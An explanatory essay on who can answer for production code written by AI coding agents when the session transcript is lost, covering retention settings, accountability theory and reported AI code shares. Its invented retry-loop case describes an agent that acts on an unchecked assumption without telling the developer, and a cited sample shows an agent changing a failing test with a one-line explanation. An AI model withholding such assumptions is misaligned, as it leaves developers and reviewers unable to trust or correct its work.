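# Accountability for production code written by AI when the reasoning behind it is not recorded

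## What an AI coding session does and what it leaves behind

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. At some large software companies, coding agents now write most of the new code, including production code, which runs in a live product or service.

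People who are accountable for production code eventually have to explain why it does what it does. When people wrote the code, a colleague could ask the author. An AI agent weighs options and makes assumptions during a session, which is one continuous run of work, by the agent alone or with a person, from the first instruction to the end. The coding tool usually records the session in a log called the transcript. Teams often do not keep the transcript with the code, so the only account of why the code was written that way may be lost.

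### Commits, pull requests and blame

Most software teams store their code in a version control system, usually Git. A repository is the stored code with all its history. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author name, a date and a message describing the change. Git takes the author name from a setting on the machine, so a commit that an agent makes on a developer's laptop ordinarily carries the developer's name.

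A diff shows the line-by-line differences between two versions of the code, with removed and added lines marked. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version. Hosting sites such as GitHub display it as a diff with a description and a discussion thread. In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves the proposed change before the merge. Reviewers work from the diff, the description and the results of automated tests.

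The command `git blame` prints each line of a file with the last commit that changed it, and that commit's author and date. Engineers run it when they don't understand a line or when a line has broken something. Despite its name, it doesn't always identify who is responsible for a line, since a person who only re-indented the line appears as its last author.

### A session, step by step

The following session is invented but ordinary. A company sells subscriptions online. Its payment service sends each charge to an outside processor, and requests occasionally fail because the network times out. Ruth, a developer, asks a coding agent to retry failed charges, with at most three attempts and no new infrastructure. She tells it that the release is on Thursday.

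The agent reads four files: the function that sends a charge, the processor's client library, the configuration and the existing tests. It then weighs two designs. One is a loop that waits a second or two and sends the charge again while the customer's page is still loading. The other puts the failed charge in a queue for a background program to pick up later. The agent rejects the queue, telling Ruth that the service doesn't have one and that setting one up would break her rule about infrastructure. Ruth agrees.

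After a timeout, it is unclear whether the processor charged the card before the connection dropped, so sending the request again could charge the customer twice. Many processors guard against this with an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize a repeated request and treat it as the same charge. The client library sends the order number in a field named "reference", and the agent assumes, without checking the processor's documentation, that the processor treats this field as an idempotency key. The assumption appears in one line of the agent's reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, but the agent never mentions it in its messages to Ruth.

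The agent edits the charge function and runs the tests. One fails because the new loop also resends charges that the bank has declined, and an old test checks that a declined card gets only one attempt. The agent limits the loop to timeouts, adds a test and runs them all again, and they pass. The new test uses a simulated processor that never charges twice, whatever it receives. The agent commits the change under Ruth's name with the message "Add retry for failed charges". A colleague reads the forty-line diff in the pull request, finds it tidy and approves it.

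Ten weeks later, a customer complains about being charged twice. An engineer runs `git blame` on the retry loop and finds Ruth's name, a date and a five-word commit message.

### What the repository keeps

| Item from the session | In the repository? | In the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| The retry loop | Yes, as a diff | Yes, as the agent's edits |
| The commit message | Yes | Yes |
| The new test | Yes | Yes |
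| Ruth's instruction, with the ban on new infrastructure | No | Yes |
| The queue design and the reason against it | No | Yes, because the agent explained it in a reply |
| The failed test run | No | Yes, as command output |
| The assumption about duplicate charges | No | Only if the tool saves the reasoning trace in readable form |

Even before AI, developers often kept the reasons for a design in their heads and took them along when they left, as Pan notes in *The Transcript Remembers What the Commit Message Forgot*, an essay on session logs. Some teams write architecture decision records for large choices, such as which database to use, but nobody writes one for a special case in a retry loop, which is the sort of thing people ask about six months later. Pan cites Anthropic's research on Claude Code, in which a typical user prompt led to about ten agent actions and some 2,400 words of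 output. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions in those sessions, and the agent made roughly 80% of the execution decisions. If that holds generally, no person made most of the small choices in such code, and a one-line commit message has to cover them all. Pan adds that Git keeps no record of an attempt abandoned before it is committed.

### What a transcript contains

According to *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a Codex transcript contains every prompt, model response, tool call and approval decision, with timestamps and token counts. A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside the conversation, such as read a file or run a command. Claude Code transcripts are much the same. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a manual page for corporate customers, includes a short sample in which a user asks for a fix to a failing login test. The agent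 says it will read the test file, reads it, and then says that the test "was asserting on a stale expiry timestamp" and that it has updated it. The agent has decided that the test was wrong and the login code was right, and it explains this decision in only one sentence. The sample is an illustration, but real sessions contain many decisions explained this briefly.

The versions on Anthropic's servers are also incomplete. Anthropic reconstructs them from the requests that reach its models, so anything that happened on the laptop and never went into a request is missing. By default, the export cuts each tool input and each piece of tool output at 10,000 bytes, though a reader can raise the limit to about a megabyte. The export also leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions that the tool gives the model before the user types anything.

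### Where transcripts go

The record of a session is usually kept on the developer's own machine. Claude Code writes each session to a plain-text file in the user's home directory and deletes it after 30 days, unless the user sets a different period of at least one day. Recent versions keep sessions of any age if the user started or last continued them in the Claude desktop app. A developer can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, or delete all of a project's transcripts with one command. The programmer Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of these logs, called the automatic deletion "a nasty default behavior" and postponed it by 274 years in his settings file. Other developers learn of the deletion late, and Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* gives one example.

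Codex also saves transcripts locally by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives no expiry date for them, but a user can turn saving off or cap the size of the history file, in which case Codex drops the oldest entries first. *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the command-line option `--ephemeral` stops Codex from writing the session file at all. With both tools, the file is stored on one person's disk, so a colleague reviewing the pull request does not have it. *AI Sessions*, a catalogue of archiving tools, warns that a disk failure or a reinstalled operating system can destroy the file.

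Short retention is reasonable because transcripts contain everything that passes through a tool, including any passwords and access keys that a command prints. File permissions are the only protection for the local copy. Anthropic advises users who worry about this to shorten the retention period. This limits the damage from a stolen laptop, but it also removes the evidence an engineer would want ten weeks later.

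The vendor may also keep a copy on its servers, for a time that depends on the kind of account. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that the company keeps individual subscribers' Claude Code data for five years if they allow it to train models on the data and for 30 days if they do not. The standard period for business accounts is also 30 days. Anthropic's more recent *API and data retention* gives a different rule for API customers. Anthropic retains none of their prompts or outputs by default, but it requires 30-day retention for certain models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

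Large organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan can get much more. If they switch on the Compliance API, an interface for auditors and legal staff, they can retrieve the Claude Code sessions that ran on their employees' machines. Anthropic stores these sessions for six years by default, but customers can set another period, and organisations under the American health-privacy rules get at most 30 days. Reading the transcripts requires a special compliance key; an ordinary administrator's key does not work. Anthropic announced the feature as a beta in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* and named audits and legal discovery as its uses. The feature does not cover sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, sessions that go through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, sessions in which the developer signed in with an API key, or sessions that ended before the organisation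 turned capture on.

OpenAI's *Codex manual* lists audit logs, available through a compliance interface, as a feature of the Enterprise plan. OpenAI keeps the data on its compliance log platform for a shorter period, 30 days. A customer that wants a longer history must regularly download and store the logs itself.

Finally, the vendor may keep nothing. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes an arrangement, open to qualified enterprise customers, in which Anthropic does not store prompts and responses after returning the response, unless the law requires it or the session breaks its usage policy. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years. The arrangement covers only Anthropic's servers, but if the developer has also stopped the tool from saving a local file, there may be no transcript anywhere.

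### Who can see the reasoning trace

Pan and *AI Sessions* both count reasoning traces among the things that a transcript preserves. For Claude models this is true only in a weak sense. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the model's raw reasoning, though a customer can ask for a summary written by a different model. On the newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic by default returns an empty field and a copy of the full text, encrypted with a key that Anthropic holds. The software has to send this copy back so that the model can continue from it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in his own Claude Code logs and finding a 600-character signature but no text. Anthropic also never includes the model's thinking in the six-year enterprise transcripts.

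Codex has settings to turn off reasoning summaries, hide reasoning from the display, and show the raw reasoning text. The last setting works only with models that emit that text, and OpenAI gives its own open model gpt-oss as an example. Between them, the two tools can show, summarise or withhold reasoning, and what the user sees can depend as much on the model as on the tool.

### Three meanings of "unrecorded"

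People who say the reasoning behind a piece of code is unrecorded may mean that nobody ever wrote it down. Ruth's agent never told her about its assumption on duplicate charges. The line in its reasoning trace may survive as an encrypted string on her laptop, but that is of no use to her company. Edits can also go unrecorded. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension to the code editor VS Code that logs what GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, does to a file. It was built because existing tools could not reliably tell an agent's edits from a person's. The extension was tried on 18 students. It kept no record of the inline suggestions that a student turned down, and its log had a gap for one student whose agent made its changes through the command line.

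They may also mean that a log existed and that a person or a default setting deleted it. Ruth's transcript, which contained the reason against the queue, was kept for 30 days, and the customer complained after 70. A longer retention period would have been enough, but only if someone had set it before the transcript expired.

The log may also still exist but have no link to the code. Suppose Ruth's company has the six-year enterprise transcripts. The engineer has a commit with no session number in it. Each entry in Anthropic's list of sessions has a user, a product and a start and end time, but no repository, file or commit, and a reader can filter local sessions only by time. Somebody with a compliance key would have to pull every session from around the date of the commit, pick out Ruth's and read them until one mentioned retries. Some tools do write the link into the commit. They produce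 a session record, which is a transcript, or an extract of one, that someone has kept and tied to the code from that session. Without that link, the search would be slow but possible. It would turn up the rejected queue, Ruth's deadline and the failed test, but not the assumption that caused the double charge.

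## What it takes to be accountable for code

When the customer complains about the double charge, several people at Ruth's company might have to answer for it: Ruth, whose name is on the commit; the colleague who approved it; and the head of the payments team. Whether any of them is accountable depends on what "accountable" means. Lindberg counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of accountability in the academic literature.

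### Explaining conduct to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, gives a definition of accountability that has become particularly influential in research on algorithms. Under this definition, one party, the actor, owes another, the forum, an explanation of what it did and a justification for doing it. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to an awkward appearance in front of television cameras. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

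Suppose the head of payments calls Ruth to a review of the double charge. Ruth's job obliges her to attend and answer. The head can question her, judge her work and take her off the project. Ruth explains that she asked for retries, agreed to do without a queue and saw the tests pass. Then the head asks why the loop relies on an order number to stop the processor from charging the card again. Ruth can't answer, because she didn't know that the code relied on it. The review meets every part of Bovens's definition except that Ruth can't explain the decision that caused the double charge.

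An identifiable party is accountable for code when it must explain and justify decisions about the code to others who can judge those decisions and impose consequences. An accountability gap exists when the code's effects call for an explanation and no identifiable party can give a well-founded one. A company can quickly assign the obligation to explain by naming an owner for every file, but it is harder to ensure that each owner is able to explain the code.

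Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which software companies often offer in its place. Transparency, in the form of open records, helps a forum hold people to account, but publishing records does not oblige anyone to answer questions about them, so an archive of unread transcripts does not make anyone accountable. Control includes any means of directing conduct in advance, such as a rule that blocks a merge until the tests pass. That rule would have applied to Ruth's change without requiring an explanation from anyone.

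*An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as something that basically takes place after the event, even where a forum monitors the actor along the way. For code, the delay may be ten weeks or ten years. Different forums also want different things, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The same commit may satisfy an auditor who wants proof that a second person approved the change, but not the engineer who has to repair the loop and needs to know what it assumes about the processor.

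Lindberg objects that describing accountability in terms of an actor and a forum only restates the classic understanding in new words, and blurs the line between accountability and other constraints on an actor's power. That may be a fair complaint about political theory, but Bovens's version is still useful for code because it treats the duty to explain, which is not met in Ruth's review, as one element among several.

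### Authorship, attribution, cause, blame and liability

The agent wrote the text of the retry loop, and Ruth decided that there should be one. When people write code by hand, the same person usually does both and is the natural person to ask about the code, so authorship and accountability look like one thing. Here they are separate, because the agent made the choice that matters and a company cannot discipline a coding agent or call it to a hearing in Bovens's sense.

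Attribution identifies who or what wrote a piece of code. `git blame` misleadingly attributes the loop to Ruth. Her company could fix this by labelling the commit with the agent's name and model version. An engineer would then know that an AI system wrote the loop and on what day, but the label would not explain why the loop relies on the order number.

Causal responsibility is spread even more widely. The loop caused the second charge, but so did the network timeout, the fact that the processor ignored the "reference" field, and the test that could not have caught the problem. A list of causes shows the head of payments where to intervene, but it doesn't identify anyone who owes her an explanation, and some causes, such as the timeout, can't owe her one.

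*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, adopts Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates and updates that account. Whether Ruth was at fault depends on what happened in the session. She would have been careless to merge the change if the agent had told her that it had not checked the processor's documentation, but much less so if it had assured her that duplicates were impossible. In fact it told her nothing, but her company cannot establish that once the transcript is gone. A person can also be accountable without being to blame. Bovens points out that forums often judge an actor's conduct favourably, and a developer who explains a sensible decision that turned out badly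 has given a full account of it.

Cooper and colleagues distinguish a liable party, who steps forward to compensate the victim, from an accountable party, who steps forward to answer. Ruth's company can refund the second charge within the hour, before anyone has opened the code. Under strict liability rules, a company must pay even if nobody shows that it did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must pay hides other valuable parts of responsibility, including answerability.

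People can also take responsibility that nobody could have forced on them. Nyholm and Lang, writing about medical AI whose workings doctors cannot inspect, propose that those involved should volunteer for some moral responsibility even when they are not strictly blameworthy. In Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, the programmer Marty Lamb similarly argues that whoever builds software owns its quality, security and maintenance, whether or not an agent wrote the code. The head of payments could follow this advice and tell the customer that the mistake was the company's. That would give the customer someone to deal with, which matters a good deal, but the head would still be unable to explain the mistake.

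### Why nobody steps forward

Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability and expected them to lead to more and more harms from computers that nobody answers for. Cooper and colleagues find that all four still exist in the age of machine learning, and each can be seen in the retry case.

Nissenbaum calls one barrier "many hands", a term from earlier work on government. When many people contribute to a system, the person closest to the failure may not be the one who made the decision behind it. Ruth set the task, the agent designed the loop, a colleague approved it, strangers wrote the client library and another company runs the processor. Another barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards that no one could answer for. Cooper and colleagues add that statistical systems make this excuse more plausible, because experts regard a certain rate of error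 as inherent in them. Saying "the AI got it wrong" in a review meeting also treats the error as one that no one could answer for.

That sentence also makes the computer a scapegoat, which is Nissenbaum's third barrier. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a manufacturer blames the user for misusing an automated system, as has happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. Ruth could easily be blamed in the same way, since her name is on the commit. The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for its effects in the terms of service.

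### The responsibility gap and the human reviewer

Philosophers have a more radical worry, that for some machines no person is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary practice with machines, in which the operator is responsible while a machine behaves as its manual specifies and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Both rules assume that people are responsible only for what they know about and can control. A learning machine undermines that knowledge and control because it changes its own rules while it runs. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had altered its settings after delivery, and the landlord did nothing wrong. Matthias uses the term "responsibility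 gap" for the class of cases in which nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

AI-written code mostly falls outside that class. A coding agent runs on a neural network, and Matthias is right that nobody can read off what such a network has learned. But the retry loop is ordinary program text that doesn't learn and does in production exactly what its forty lines specify. It is closer to what Matthias calls symbolic systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct at any time.

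Software companies have experts, and one of them usually approves an AI's change before it reaches production. Matthias discusses this kind of review in a footnote on software that diagnoses lung cancer. He calls having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it the "trivial solution", but that software exists for places that have no such expert. Ruth or her colleague could have predicted the double charge from the diff and the processor's documentation. Approval by someone who has not understood the code is a weaker safeguard, but that person's ignorance is still avoidable, and Matthias's argument depends on unavoidable ignorance.

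*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that organisations can produce such gaps without using a machine that learns. The table applies the paper's scheme to AI-written code that a person has approved.

| Gap | What is missing | Does it arise for approved AI-written code? |
|---|---|---|
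| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for a harm | Sometimes. The approver could have checked the code, but may have had no reason to suspect a hidden assumption. |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | Yes. Ruth cannot tell a colleague why the loop trusts the order number. |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to a public forum | Only where a public body relies on the code, for instance to calculate benefits. |
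| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or will to prevent harm in advance | Yes, if each person assumes that the agent, the tests or someone else has done the checking. |

Moral accountability fits the retry case best. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain it through the everyday "why" questions people ask to understand each other, often without wanting to blame anyone. Their example is a doctor who cannot explain to a patient how diagnostic software reached its result, and they single out engineers who can no longer discuss with each other what they are building and why. Such questions are useful partly because people who expect to explain themselves pay more attention to how their work affects others.

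*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Ruth's company had plenty of control, since anyone there could have stopped the merge, but it now lacks knowledge. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) claims to prove that accountability for groups of humans and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions. The retry case can be explained without that result, because checking the documentation once would have prevented the problem.

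Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by the philosophers Simpson and Müller that gaps in culpability are not new, because bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. The comparison is also weak when the issue is explanation, because investigators of a collapse can ordinarily study the drawings and load calculations. They may conclude that nobody was culpable, but they can reach that conclusion because the engineers' reasoning is still available to examine. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, likewise starts from the premise that closing the gaps in culpability and public accountability requires evidence that somebody has to produce.

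### The argument in five steps

The case that unrecorded sessions undermine accountability runs as follows.

1. Accountability for code needs someone who can say why the code is as it is.
2. For AI-written code, that "why" arises largely in the session.
3. Teams often do not keep the session.
4. Nothing else reliably supplies the answer.
5. So the code lacks an accountable party in the full sense.

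A party that is accountable "in the full sense" is both obliged and able to explain the code. The words "largely" and "often" limit the conclusion to a good deal of AI-written code, but far from all of it. Premise 3 follows from how today's tools store and delete transcripts. Premise 4 depends on how well reviewers, tests, the law and formal checks can make up for a missing explanation. The other two premises are more philosophical, and neither is secure as stated.

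Both older and newer writing support Premise 1. According to Matthias, responsibility ordinarily means, in part, that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that AI agents often act jointly with their users or developers. People can therefore be responsible for what the agent does, but accountability must then come from those who understand why it acted.

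Heads of organisations, however, routinely answer for decisions they never heard of. Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the minister or director appears before the forum and takes the blame for everyone below. She doesn't need to know the reason for a decision herself, but somebody below her must, so that she can question her staff, and they can question theirs, until they reach someone who knows. At Ruth's company, the head of payments can ask Ruth, but Ruth would have to look for the reason in the session, which she can't do if the transcript no longer exists.

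A more damaging objection is that an engineer can often justify code without knowing its history. Anyone who understands payments can explain why a payment loop retries after a timeout but not after a declined card, whether or not the AI that wrote it had the same reason. The 1986 paper *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, by the computer scientists David Parnas and Paul Clements, goes further. It advises programmers to document a system as if they had designed it in an orderly way, because later readers need a sound justification more than an accurate account of the false starts.

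Premise 1 is too strong if it demands the original reason for every line, because a well-founded explanation from careful study of the code is often enough. But the premise holds in a narrower form, which requires the original reason when it lies outside the code. Reading the code won't reveal that Ruth had forbidden new infrastructure, so an engineer considering a queue can't tell whether the ban still holds or ever existed. Nor will it reveal whether the agent checked the processor's documentation or merely assumed. And a forum that wants to know whether someone was careless has to find out what that person knew at the time, which a later justification can't show, however good it is.

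### Where the reasons arise

The best support for Premise 2, that the reasons for the code are in the session, comes from research on how programmers work with agents. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a short instruction leaves out crucial details, which agents silently fill in. It describes an invented developer, Nikos, who is building a website for academic conferences and asks an agent to restrict who can see what about a submitted paper. One line of the agent's long plan proposes hiding the reviewers' names from the authors. Nikos accepts the plan without noticing that the reviewers will see the authors' names, or that he had a choice in the matter. Because he never chose this arrangement, he could not later explain why he preferred it.

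Their remedy is a tool, Aporia, that puts such choices to the programmer as yes-or-no questions, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each of them. Fourteen programmers added features to an existing codebase with Aporia or with an ordinary planning agent. With Aporia, their picture of the program matched the code more closely. The study is small, and the people who ran it also built the tool. But it suggests that how much reasoning stays hidden in a session depends partly on the tool's design, and Nikos can later explain a decision if he made it by answering a question.

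Some reasons exist before the session starts. Ruth's deadline and her ban on new infrastructure came from her or her company, and she could still explain them months later. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, expects this to become more common, as engineers spend less time on first drafts of code and more on stating what they want, under which constraints and with what evidence of success. He bases this on his interpretation of research papers, talks and essays by prominent figures, not on measurements. If he is right, the specifications that people write and keep will contain more of the reasoning. However, Kasibatla and colleagues cite studies in which programmers struggled to check an agent's code against its plan and lost track of their own decisions in pages of prose. Specifications also don't normally include details as small as an assumption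 about one field in a client library.

Other choices may have no reason behind them. For example, the loop waits a second or two between attempts. The agent may have chosen that delay by weighing the customer's patience against the processor's recovery time, or it may have reproduced a number that is common in the code it learned from. In the second case, the session never contained a reason to record. Whether a model's reasoning trace would accurately show which of the two happened is a separate problem. Human programmers also copy numbers from old code, but they can usually say that they did.

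Premise 2 therefore holds best for small implementation decisions, which agents mostly make, such as the one that led to the double charge. It holds less well for large decisions about what to build.

### Human programmers rarely recorded their reasons either

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that if production code without recorded reasons has no accountable party, then most of the world's software never had one. For decades, researchers have proposed notations for recording design reasoning. Kasibatla and colleagues borrow one that lists the questions a designer faced, the options and the criteria for choosing between them. Few working programmers ever kept such records. In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched seventeen developers at a large software company to learn what information they needed. The reason someone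 had written code in a particular way was among the things the developers most often failed to find out on the spot, and they often had to put work aside because the only person who knew was unavailable.

The computer scientist Peter Naur gave a deeper version of this objection in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, an understanding that lets them explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part of it and see how best to change it. He considered the code and its documentation by-products. He described a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, to extend it to a slightly larger language. The team had the full code, extensive documentation with design notes, and the original programmers' advice. It still proposed changes that ignored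 the strengths of the existing design, including some that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone.

If Naur is right, a transcript could never have held everything important about the retry loop, and losing it matters less than the five-step argument suggests. But his account also makes the team's own understanding matter more. He argues that a program stays alive because certain people understand it, and that they understand it because they wrote it. Martian Software's essay similarly notes that programmers never had to treat understanding as separate work, because writing the code largely forced them to understand it. When an agent writes the code, a team can merge a program that none of its members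 has ever understood. On Naur's view, a human-written program dies some time after its authors leave, but the retry loop may already have been dead when the team merged it.

The usual reply to the objection is that a human author who left no record of their reasoning can still be asked about it. If Ruth had written the loop herself, the head of payments could have asked her about the order number. She might have said that she assumed it was an idempotency key and never checked. That answer would be embarrassing but complete, and the company would know from it what to look for in the rest of her code.

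This reply is weaker than it looks, because people leave, forget and rationalise. Bovens notes that officials often move on before it becomes obvious that their ideas failed, and he describes the conduct of organisations as a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Lamb observes that anyone who has programmed for long has found their own old code and wondered what they were thinking. A developer who confidently explains a two-year-old decision may be making up the reason in good faith. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers praised its quality, and none mentioned its position.

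Human-written and AI-written code still differ, most of all while the code is new. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the loss of a team's shared understanding of its own system, and "intent debt" for the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI agents need to change the code safely. Human programmers have always accumulated intent debt, but for the first months or years the author still understood the code and could answer for it. With AI-written code, a team can take on both debts at once. At Ruth's company, the commit message was five words long and the developer never knew what the loop assumed.

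Asking the agent again doesn't recover the original reasoning, because a new session has no memory of the old one. The agent reads the loop as any newcomer would and offers a plausible justification. It might well spot the risk of double charges, but it couldn't tell whether the earlier session had considered it.

Over ten years the difference shrinks to very little, since a human author has probably left or forgotten the reasoning by then. The AI-written loop even starts with an advantage, because the transcript recorded why it didn't use a queue without any effort from Ruth. If she had designed the loop alone, she probably would never have written the reason down. Until the transcript expired, her company had a better record of that decision than has ever existed for most human-written code.

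## How the gap grows with the share of code that AI writes

A company can tolerate one retry loop that nobody can explain, but it may end up with thousands of such cases. The number depends on how much of its code AI writes, how many sessions it keeps a record of, and how much of the code from unrecorded sessions its people understand. The figures that companies publish are mostly about how much of their code AI writes.

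### The shares that companies report

Google's reported share of new code generated by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, and the company announced 75% in April 2026. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes the chief executive describing this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Anthropic's share rose faster. Its *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

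| Company | Stated share | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 75%, April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote |
| OpenAI | About 80%, 2026 | The company's code, without a further definition |
| Snap | At least 65%, April 2026 | New code that AI generated |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30%, April 2025 | Code in some projects |
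| Chime | 84%, 2026 | Shipped code that AI helped to write |

OpenAI's 80% figure comes from a conference talk by its president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) quotes him as adding that it is hard to know what percentage AI isn't writing, so the figure seems to be more an impression than a measurement. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, collects many such claims and warns that some refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to work that AI only assisted. A tool that completes a line of code and an agent that writes a whole feature can both count as assistance, but only the agent makes design decisions that the developer may never know about.

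Small differences in how the share of AI-written code is defined can change the figure a lot. Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes a target at Meta for the first half of 2026 that 65% of the engineers on some teams would use AI to write more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer commits the same amount, such a team could meet the target with AI writing just under half of its code.

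Figures also vary within a single company. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his own code. Thubron quotes Anthropic's chief financial officer as saying "90%-plus" for the company. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes an earlier claim that Anthropic had reached 90%. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all sell coding tools, so high figures also help advertise their products.

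Respondents to a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that this estimate and Google's figure measure different things, and that nobody has measured the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry.

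People outside these companies can count the traces that agents leave in public repositories. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports GitHub's finding that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all pull requests on its platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Other counts are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a private tracker, found agent markings on 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled up to late September. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found agents listed as co-authors on 10% of pull requests in a million repositories of critical open-source code in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. All three count pull requests regardless of length. They also miss changes like Ruth's, which carry no sign of the agent that wrote them, so GitHub calls its figure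 a floor.

The counts all show the AI-written share rising, and a share well above half is plausible for new code at several large companies. The volume of code has grown as well. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the AI-written code alone was more than six times everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports Anthropic's caveat that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. But a line that adds little value can still cause a fault that somebody has to explain.

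### A model with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the three quantities combine. Let *a* be the share of changes that AI writes, *r* the share of those changes that have a session record, and *q* the share of the rest that some person can explain. The unexplained share of all changes, *u*, is then

u = a(1 − r)(1 − q)

Suppose a company keeps session records for a tenth of its AI-written changes and somebody can explain half of the others, so r = 0.1 and q = 0.5. These inputs are invented, so the results only illustrate how the formula behaves. When AI writes 80% of changes, u is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. When it writes 25%, u is 11%.

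The gap seems wider for failures than for the average change, because a fault can involve several changes at once, as the double charge did. If a fault involves five changes, the chance that it includes at least one nobody can explain is 1 − (1 − u)^5. When u is 36%, that chance is 1 − 0.64^5, or about 89%.

| AI-written share of changes | Unexplained share, u | Chance of an unexplained change if the five come from two sessions | Same chance if all five are independent |
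|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| 50% | 23% | 40% | 72% |
| 80% | 36% | 59% | 89% |

The last column assumes that whether someone can explain one change is independent of whether anyone can explain the next. Real changes come in clusters. An agent may make all five in one session, and the company either kept a record of that session or didn't. The same developer may have supervised all five changes and understood them all. If either all five can be explained or none can, the chance is u. If the changes come from two sessions, and within each session either all can be explained or none can, the chance lies between u and the value in the last column, as the third column shows.

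The formula also treats the changes behind a fault as a random sample of all changes. Faulty changes may lack an explanation more often than the average change, because an assumption that nobody noticed is both hard to explain and likely to cause trouble. If so, the gap is larger than the formula's estimate. However, an investigator does not always need to understand all five changes. An engineer who finds that the processor ignored the order number can stop the double charges without learning why the loop waits two seconds.

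The model counts any change with a session record as explained, even though Ruth's transcript, for example, would not have contained the assumption that mattered. It also leaves out human-written changes, as if somebody could explain every one of them. Let *h* be the share of human-written changes that nobody can explain. The total share of unexplained changes is then u + (1 − a)h. If h is 0.3, another invented number, the total rises only from 34% to 42% as AI's share goes from 25% to 80%. If h is 0.45, the total stays at 45% whatever share AI writes.

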